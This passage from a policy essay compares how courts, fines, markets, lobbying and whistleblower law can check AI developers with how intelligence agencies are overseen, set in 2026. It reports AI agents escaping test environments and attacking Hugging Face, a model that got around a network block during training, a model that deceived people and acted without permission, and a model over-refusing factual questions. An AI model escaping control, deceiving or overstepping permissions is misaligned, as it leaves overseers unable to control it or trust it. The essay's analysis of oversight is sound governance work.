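Other government cases have produced less evidence so far, mainly because they are new. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. In October eight more states sued in their own courts, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged delusions and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states also want the courts to bar OpenAI from building models that can improve themselves unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge may well decide that this request has too little to do with the harm to children. But if these cases reach discovery, nine states will be able to demand records from the same company, and what one state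 makes public will help the others.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It is seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and reportedly plans to take testimony from top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Most of what companies give the FTC in an investigation is confidential by law, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or publishes a report.

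### How a developer can keep evidence private

A company cannot claim state secrets on its own behalf, but it can claim trade secrets, and a developer's code, training methods and test results may all qualify. California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a state appeals court set out how to apply this rule. The company must first show that the information is a trade secret. The other side must then show that it needs the information to prove or defend its case. If the other side does so, the company must explain why a protective order would not be enough to protect the information. A litigant's need can therefore override a trade secret claim, which it can never do for a state secret under *Reynolds*.

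A protective order typically lets only the lawyers, their experts and the judge see the most sensitive documents, and they may use them only for that case. Bonta's lawyers could therefore learn exactly how OpenAI's agents got out but be unable to tell the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. A state that wants its lawsuits to help its other overseers should ask at the outset for an order that allows sharing with them. California's courts presume that evidence is open to the public once a party files it to support an argument about the merits, but not while it stays in the lawyers' files.

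Developers have more strongly resisted laws that make them publish information. In December 2025, xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over a state law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. The company called the law "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Law360 reported in *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, and argued that compelled disclosure violates free speech. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. An xAI victory could weaken transparency laws across the country, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Discovery is less vulnerable to such challenges because a judge can let the other side see the material without making it public.

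Ordinary plaintiffs often have trouble reaching discovery. They must first file a complaint specific enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and the facts they need may be inside the developer's systems. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* cites xAI's claim that OpenAI used its trade secrets. To trace any stolen code through a model, xAI would need forensic access that nobody gets before discovery. An attorney general can partly avoid this problem with an investigative subpoena, even if the first answers give little detail.

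Arbitration clauses also keep many users out of court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers send most disputes to a private arbitrator, who usually allows less discovery than a court would and whose decision seldom becomes public. The clause does not bind people who never agreed to it, such as the victims of a shooting that a user planned with ChatGPT. It does not bind the government either. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a federal agency could sue an employer even though the affected worker had signed an arbitration agreement, and California courts have applied the same reasoning to state officials.

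A settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed to settle with families who blamed chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides, and kept the terms confidential. The families may have had good reasons to accept, but a state can hold out for disclosure, as Minnesota did after suing the cigarette makers in 1994. Its 1998 settlement opened tens of millions of pages of the companies' internal documents to the public. California could ask OpenAI for the same disclosure, with exceptions for details that would help someone repeat the attack.

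### When a court comes too late

California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is fast for a state government. A trial may be a year or more away, and appeals could add several more years, as they did for Wikimedia. OpenAI will have trained new models long before then, and an order written to address the July 2026 tests may not fit them.

Judges can act sooner through a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues. In September 2026, Florida asked for one that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida filed it, Pusateri said that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Florida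 still has reason to want an order because OpenAI decides when the pause ends, but a judge may see less urgency in granting one while training is paused.

California's courts grant governments quick orders more readily than most courts do. If the state shows that it will probably win under a statute that provides for injunctions, such as the Unfair Competition Law, the judge presumes that delay would harm the public more than the order would harm the defendant. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. A narrow request, such as keeping the most capable agents in an isolated environment with monitoring on, would therefore have a better chance than a request to halt all development.

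Even a court that finds a violation may let it continue for a while. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against the NSA's phone-records programme, but later that year it refused to stop the collection during the 180 days Congress had allowed for winding it down. A judge in a case against a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily be just as cautious.

A developer can be sued, so an overseer can get sworn answers and original records from it. The FISA court had neither when it accepted the NSA's description of the alert list. The possibility of a suit probably also makes the company's voluntary reports more careful, because a false statement can become evidence against it. An overseer gets the most from the possibility of a suit by acting early, as fifteen Republican attorneys general did in the summer of 2026. They demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the attack,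 so that the logs would still exist when someone had the power to ask for them. But a lawsuit usually requires an incident that somebody outside the company knows about. If agents do something irreversible, a judge can only decide who pays for it. To prevent that, an overseer needs the power to inspect a developer while the tests are running, before there are grounds for a suit.

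## Commercial incentives as a means of pressure and a source of resistance

A developer has reasons to take care even when nobody is suing it, because it depends on people who can take their money elsewhere. An intelligence agency is funded by Congress and has no domestic rival. Congress can hardly punish an agency by cutting its whole budget, because the public would lose the protection the agency provides. Even cutting funds for a single program may not end the work. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data, but a classified annex let parts of the research continue elsewhere.

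Financial pressure can work on AI companies even though it has worked poorly on intelligence agencies. Congress had little financial leverage over the agencies because it was their only source of funds and had nobody else to do their work. An AI company, however, can lose customers, investors and contracts to competitors, so its overseer need not rely on permits and inspections alone. Inspections are still worthwhile, because financial pressure only works on conduct that somebody outside the company knows about. Companies can also use commerce to resist oversight in ways that agencies cannot.

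### Fines

In its case over the Hugging Face attack, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, whose board the foundation appoints. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation for each of 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000.

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year. That is about $133,000 a minute, so OpenAI would earn the penalty back in three minutes. The revenue figure is uncertain, but even if it were half as large, earning the penalty back would take only six minutes.

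| Basis for the penalty | Amount | Time for OpenAI to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit, 80 incidents and two defendants | $400,000 | 3 minutes |
| SB 53's maximum, if it had covered 80 violations | $80 million | 10 hours |
| EU AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide yearly turnover | $2.1 billion | 11 days |

Courts may count violations differently. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. He counted about 275,000 violations, including the instructions packed with individual devices, at $1,250 each. An appeals court reduced the penalty to $302 million in 2022. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If a court found that OpenAI's safety assurances had misled 100,000 Californians and counted each as a violation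 by both defendants, the maximum would be $500 million. Bonta would have to show that those people saw the assurances, which is harder than counting the instructions packed with devices.

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its case against OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but the number of violations will matter much more than the fine for each. The European Union avoids having to count violations by tying its maximum fine to a company's turnover. The European Commission's power to impose these fines is so new that nobody knows how close to the maximum it will go.

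Other remedies could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. To make the company give up profits, the state would have to show which profits came from cutting corners on testing, which could be hard because tests don't earn revenue directly. An injunction is probably the bigger threat. At the reported rate, OpenAI takes in about $5.8 billion a month, so an injunction that cost it a tenth of one month's revenue would exceed 1,000 times the $400,000.

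To calculate a fine, the overseer must know what happened and how often. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, notes from the complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 losses of control when it gave the state the higher figure. By the same method, the public figure would have supported a penalty of just $135,000. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about last summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is fair for Anthropic's three break-ins, which nobody detected at the time, but too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed it.

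### Market access and public contracts

A government can also keep a product out of its market. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Within days X, the social network where the images were spreading, restricted the image feature, and both countries later restored access. The governments needed no inspectors because anyone on X could see the images. The public cannot see a dangerous test inside a company, so a regulator would need access to the company's records before it could threaten to block a product over one.

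Regulators have some of their best opportunities to apply pressure when a company needs their permission for something else. OpenAI needed clearance from California Attorney General Rob Bonta in 2025 to restructure its business, and he used that leverage to obtain a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Hugging Face hack came less than a year later. Bonta could enforce the agreement, but he would have needed to see the committee's work to know whether it was reviewing the right risks.

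Governments are also large customers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies stop buying products for sensitive uses if the products rely on unevaluated frontier models. Evaluators would test each system as deployed, with its safeguards on. The rule would not cover the July attack, in which OpenAI had removed the safeguards for testing, unless agencies also asked how the company runs its experiments.

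A buyer may also push for less caution. The Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business. Procurement can therefore improve safety only when the contracting department wants more safety than the company does.

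### Investors and insurers

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business, and investors who buy in an offering can sue over a materially misleading statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also disclosed that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

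No intelligence agency has to publish anything like a securities filing, but securities law protects investors and covers public safety only where it affects the share price. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else. A near miss that cost the company nothing might never appear in a filing. If a company left out something important, the securities regulator would have to learn of it elsewhere before it could object.

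Investors did not seem put off by the mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's prospectus. The shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so investors who become worried later will have little say. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it could ignore them for a while.

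Insurers could in principle be stricter than investors, since they lose money when something goes wrong and gain nothing extra when a risky model succeeds. Companies that insure steam boilers have inspected them since the nineteenth century. An insurer of AI developers could ask for proof of monitoring and charge more to those that can't provide it. But National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that perhaps no insurer has "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophe. Insurers are selling some AI-specific policies, but they are also drafting broad AI exclusions for their ordinary ones.

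An insurer needs to know how likely a disaster is and how much a safeguard reduces that risk. Freedman and Hadfield say insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging either, and support a bill that would license independent verifiers. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this idea, but his account of the problem is consistent with what Anthropic told investors. Even with good information, insurers would have little leverage over a company rich enough to go without cover, unless a legislature made insurance compulsory, as states do for drivers.

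### Customers and rivals

Unlike the NSA, OpenAI can lose customers quickly. Some users left ChatGPT in early 2026 in response to news reports that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon. One tracking firm estimated that American uninstalls of the app nearly quadrupled in a day. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

There is less evidence that customers punish a company for unsafe testing. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from roughly 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models, and thinks the company struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI. In the same quarter, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins. Customers can easily judge whether a model writes good code, but not whether the company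 monitored the model properly during training. An overseer that wants customers to care about this would have to publish findings that let them compare companies.

Rivals understand the technology better than customers do and have more reason to look for faults. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. But both companies had agreed to the exercise and tested models that were already public, so neither could have discovered from it that the other's agents were escaping during internal tests.

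A competitor can sue over false advertising that costs it sales, though no frontier developer seems to have done so over another's safety claims. To sue, a developer would need to know that the claim was false, and it might worry about what discovery would reveal about its own tests. Many rivals also have a financial stake in each other. The Tech Portal puts Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic at more than $100 billion each. Anthropic has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX's AI division, which competes with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX receives about $3.1 billion a month, which gives it a strong reason to keep Anthropic in business. An overseer should therefore treat rivals as useful technical witnesses but ask who owns and supplies whom.

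### Racing

Cautious developers also risk falling behind their competitors. Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Yet on the day of the listing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also said the company would not bend to business pressure. He may mean it, but if a rival releases a stronger model while Anthropic is still testing, his promises will be hard to reconcile with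 the company's statements to investors.

Anthropic's bills add to the pressure. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Most customers pay by usage, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains, so a pause in sales would cut the company's income but leave most of its costs in place.

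Developers can resist commercial pressure. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a pause of some months, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. Intelligence agencies feel they are racing foreign services, but an agency that stops to fix a problem does not lose its budget to a competitor. Rules that bind every developer would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. The overseer would need comparable information about all developers to enforce such rules fairly.

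### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies can try to change the law that governs them. In its June 2026 proposal, OpenAI asked Congress to make independent audits compulsory and to require government tests of the most capable models before release. Both requirements would add to federal law, but the company also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks and to let the federal evaluator recommend changes without being able to block a release. If the evaluator missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a developer could gain from lobbying to keep the evaluator's budget small.

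Beyond publishing policy papers, the AI industry funds election campaigns. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who prefer light national rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI rules. Industry money therefore supports both sides of the debate, but legislators who write AI laws now have to consider who will fund their next opponents.

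Intelligence agencies lobby too, and they can give more frightening warnings than AI developers can. In 2007, during the debate that led to Section 702, the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, said that debating surveillance in public meant some Americans would die. Few legislators could check a warning like that because the evidence was classified, and nobody wants to have ignored one before an attack.

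This objection shows that agencies lobby too, but they have fewer ways to do it because they cannot give money to candidates and federal law restricts their use of public funds for lobbying campaigns. Their warnings also sometimes fail, as when Congress let Section 702 lapse. AI developers can combine political spending with warnings. OpenAI opens its proposal by saying that countries that harness AI successfully will shape the century, and it argues that America's lead in computing is itself a safety strategy. Legislators need their own technical advisers to judge such claims, just as they need cleared staff to judge an agency's.

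### Relocation and dependence on AI wealth

Unlike an intelligence agency, an AI developer can threaten to leave its overseer's jurisdiction. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained a commitment to stay as part of the restructuring deal that October. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman then said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

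A developer would gain less by leaving a state than its threat to leave might suggest. California's consumer law would still protect Californians who use ChatGPT, and the EU's rules would apply in Europe wherever OpenAI had its headquarters. Pennsylvania is among the 15 states that pressed OpenAI over the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, so a company that moved to another state might still face pressure from the attorney general there. Before giving way to a threat to leave, a state should find out which of its powers depend on where the company has its offices.

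California would lose more in revenue than in legal power. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The money helped turn a projected multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. Anthropic's listing will probably make the budget more dependent on AI companies, because California taxes the gains its residents make on their shares.

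California sued OpenAI anyway, so the dependence does not prevent enforcement, but it could still affect what the state asks for. Bonta has not asked the court to stop OpenAI from building models. He may be acting out of legal caution, and there is no evidence that the budget influenced him. A state could reduce the suspicion by paying for its AI overseer through fixed fees on all large developers, as New York plans to, so that the office's budget would not depend on their share prices.

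### Constitutional objections

Unlike an intelligence agency, a company can invoke freedom of speech when legislators demand a report. X Corp. did so successfully in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), after California required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. The state agreed in 2025 not to enforce them.

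Courts give governments more room to make companies disclose plain facts about a product than to make them state opinions. A rule requiring a developer to disclose which tests it ran and whether monitoring was on should therefore be safer from legal challenge than one requiring its opinion on whether AI threatens humanity. To write a factual disclosure rule, legislators have to know which facts to require.

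Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. xAI argues in its suit against California's training-data law that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A confidential report to an overseer would mostly avoid this problem, as a protective order does in court. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government has a critical interest both in protecting developers' secrets and in monitoring what they build, and she thinks it can do both at once (testimony published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

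Inspections must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because hoteliers could not have a neutral official review the demand first. The Court accepted looser rules for a few closely regulated industries and named four from its earlier cases: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI is not on that list, although a strict licensing law might persuade a court to add it.

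An AI inspector could satisfy *Patel* by sending a subpoena that the developer may contest before a judge. That would work for old logs but could be too slow for a test in progress. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was over within days. For urgent cases, the law could let a judge issue a warrant without first telling the developer, but the inspector would need some evidence to justify it. The developer can also consent in advance. A government that buys its models could write regular access into the contract, so that inspectors could look without first suspecting anything.

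## What employees can disclose, and what changes when they switch employers

An inspector seeking an urgent warrant needs evidence, and the people most likely to have it work for the developer or have just left. Intelligence agency employees also know things their overseers don't, but they can go to prison for telling a reporter, and their next employer is usually bound by the same secrecy rules. An AI researcher who speaks out risks losing a job and a lot of money, and perhaps being sued. AI researchers can also take their knowledge of good and bad practice to a competitor when they change jobs.

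### What an intelligence officer risks

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. Courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed one classified report about Russian hacking of American election systems to a news site in 2017, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months. Even a failed prosecution can end a career. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had talked to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about waste at the agency, faced up to 35 years until the government's case collapsed in 2011. By then he was working in an Apple store. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and avoided prison.

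An agency can also punish someone without a trial by withdrawing their security clearance, which shuts them out of intelligence work. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review the merits of such a decision.

CIA officers agree to submit anything they write about intelligence for review before publishing it, for the rest of their lives. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former officer who had served in Vietnam, published a memoir about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over everything he had earned from it, because he had broken his agreement and the agency's trust. The government used the same rule to win a judgment of more than $5 million in 2020 over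 Snowden's memoir and paid speeches.

Classified information leaks from intelligence agencies despite severe penalties. The agencies sent the Justice Department 120 reports of suspected leaks in 2017 and 88 in 2018, and only a handful of such reports lead to charges. David Pozen, a law professor, argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that the government tolerates most leaks because senior officials find them useful. If he is right, the penalties mainly deter people who want to reveal what their superiors would rather hide, and those are the people an overseer most needs to hear from.

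### What an AI researcher risks

Telling a reporter that an AI company rushed a safety test is not normally a crime. But the company can fire the employee who did it, since California lets employers fire people for almost any reason the law does not forbid. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says that he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that he was fired partly because of a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the firing. He then founded an investment fund that was managing more than a billion dollars within about a year. Few people who lose an AI job do that well, but no agency could have kept him from working in the field.

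Most AI staff sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and they must protect trade secrets indefinitely. The employer can sue over a breach. Prosecutors can also charge someone who steals trade secrets for another party's economic benefit. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking thousands of pages about the company's AI systems while he worked with Chinese firms. A 2016 federal provision protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect people who give a trade secret to a newspaper or report a danger that breaks no law.

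Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a much stricter agreement. They had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In May 2024 Vox, a news site, reported the terms and published some of the documents. Within days OpenAI apologised, promised not to take anyone's vested equity and began to release former employees from the agreements. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism and said it would not enforce those clauses.

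Kokotajlo and Snepp each had to choose between keeping quiet and risking a large sum by speaking, even about things that were not secret. The Supreme Court enforced Snepp's agreement, but OpenAI dropped its own after about a week of bad publicity.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 also protects employees who report safety problems, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Developers may not stop these employees from reporting or punish them for it. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in the same group who has authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

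The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53 itself. The Act defines catastrophic risk as narrowly here as it does for incident reports. A large developer breaks the Act by failing to follow its own safety framework, so an engineer who sees colleagues skip a promised test can report that without having to predict a catastrophe. Sayidali and her co-authors overlook this second ground when they object that the only safety disclosures the law protects are those about catastrophic risk. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out that, before the Act, a company that ignored its own safety policy might not have violated any law, and that many whistleblower protections cover only violations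 of law.

The limit on who can report is a more serious problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that SB 53 leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly concern the risks it covers. Someone who maintains the servers could therefore be left out, but may well be the person who notices strange network traffic. Excluded employees can still use California's older whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53, but that law would not help them report a danger that broke no rule. The staff of Irregular, the testing contractor, would have trouble claiming SB 53's protection, although they may know more about some tests than the developers do.

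Under SB 53, a judge can order a company to stop retaliating against an employee while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The Act also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This matters because employers can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. She probably could not have used SB 53, because her concerns do not seem to involve a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

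Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made the report every month, and must normally inform officers and directors every quarter. From January 2027 the Attorney General will publish a yearly summary of the reports he reviews, which will be the first official sign of how often people use the law.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be broader, covering contractors and former employees and protecting warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even one short of a catastrophe. Its main Senate sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to speed its passage in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and a Democratic colleague had also proposed nearly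 identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. That route is also uncertain because Congress has very little time left to agree on the defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Anthropic's staff have probably gained some federal whistleblower protection without any new AI law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Anthropic listed in November, so an employee who thinks the company has misled investors about its safety testing can now report it under that Act. OpenAI's employees would have a weaker claim while the company remains private.

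Intelligence officers can also legally take complaints to an inspector general or, under certain conditions, to the congressional intelligence committees. Public employees generally have stronger whistleblower rights than private ones, as Bommasani and his co-authors say, but intelligence staff come under separate laws. None of those laws allows an officer to give classified information to the press. SB 53 doesn't protect AI employees who talk to the press either, but they usually risk discipline by their employer rather than prosecution.

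### Letters, leaks and company statements

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Every signatory who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

Two years later, employees could speak up much more easily, at least on some subjects. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

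Speaking out was less risky partly because the signatories' bosses agreed with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter himself, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from both companies. The signatories did not accuse any company or reveal anything about a particular model. They also disagreed about the remedy. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. An overseer could learn from the letter that many insiders are worried, but not which test to inspect.

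The letter may have helped shift the debate. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. But Amodei had already signed the letter, and OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack only a week before the letter appeared, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

Former intelligence officials who signed a letter of their own fared worse. In October 2020, 51 of them suggested that news stories about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate, looked like a Russian operation. The CIA had reviewed and cleared their letter. President Trump revoked their clearances in January 2025. There was reason to criticise their judgement, since no good evidence of a Russian operation has emerged, but they lost their clearances for stating an opinion rather than for disclosing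 classified information.

An overseer can learn more from leaks than from letters, though some apparent leaks come from the company itself. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model deceived people more than its predecessor had, and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, discussed the results with the *Journal* on the record that same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. An insider may have tipped off the newspaper first, but there is no public evidence of that.

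Jain was fairly open about the model's faults. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that she told the *Journal* the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But the news reports do not say in how many tests the model deceived someone or what score it needed to pass, so a regulator could not tell from them whether OpenAI had been strict or had merely avoided an embarrassing launch.

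A few days earlier, OpenAI had given more precise information about a different model. During training on 20 September, that model got around a network block and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An overseer with access to the logs could check both times and ask why OpenAI took more than two hours to act on the alert.

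Real leaks have mattered too. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) mentions a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. OpenAI's executives told their staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. No official overseer or other outsider learned of it until July 2024, more than a year later, when two unnamed people spoke to the *New York Times*.

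The Vox story about OpenAI's exit agreements had a quicker effect, largely because the reporter had the documents. A reporter who has only a source's word is in a much weaker position. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery, known as Q*, shortly before it fired Altman. Reuters had not seen the warning letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received it. OpenAI later released a model that grew out of the Q* project, but the public still cannot tell whether anyone sent the warning. Sources also choose what to reveal, and some hold a grudge or own shares in a rival. An overseer should treat a leak as a reason to request records, which will show whether the source was right.

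### Why AI staff can switch employers

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce contracts that keep people out of their profession. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to exempt even narrow restrictions. Since 2024, the ban has applied regardless of where the employee signed the contract. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. California's courts have also refused to bar people from a job on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there, though some other states allow this.

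These rules probably affect how often people change employers. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer compared computer workers across American cities. College-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California, by as much as 40% of the average rate. Rates elsewhere in California were about as high as in the Valley, which suggests that state law contributed, and not just local culture. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people in other states, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

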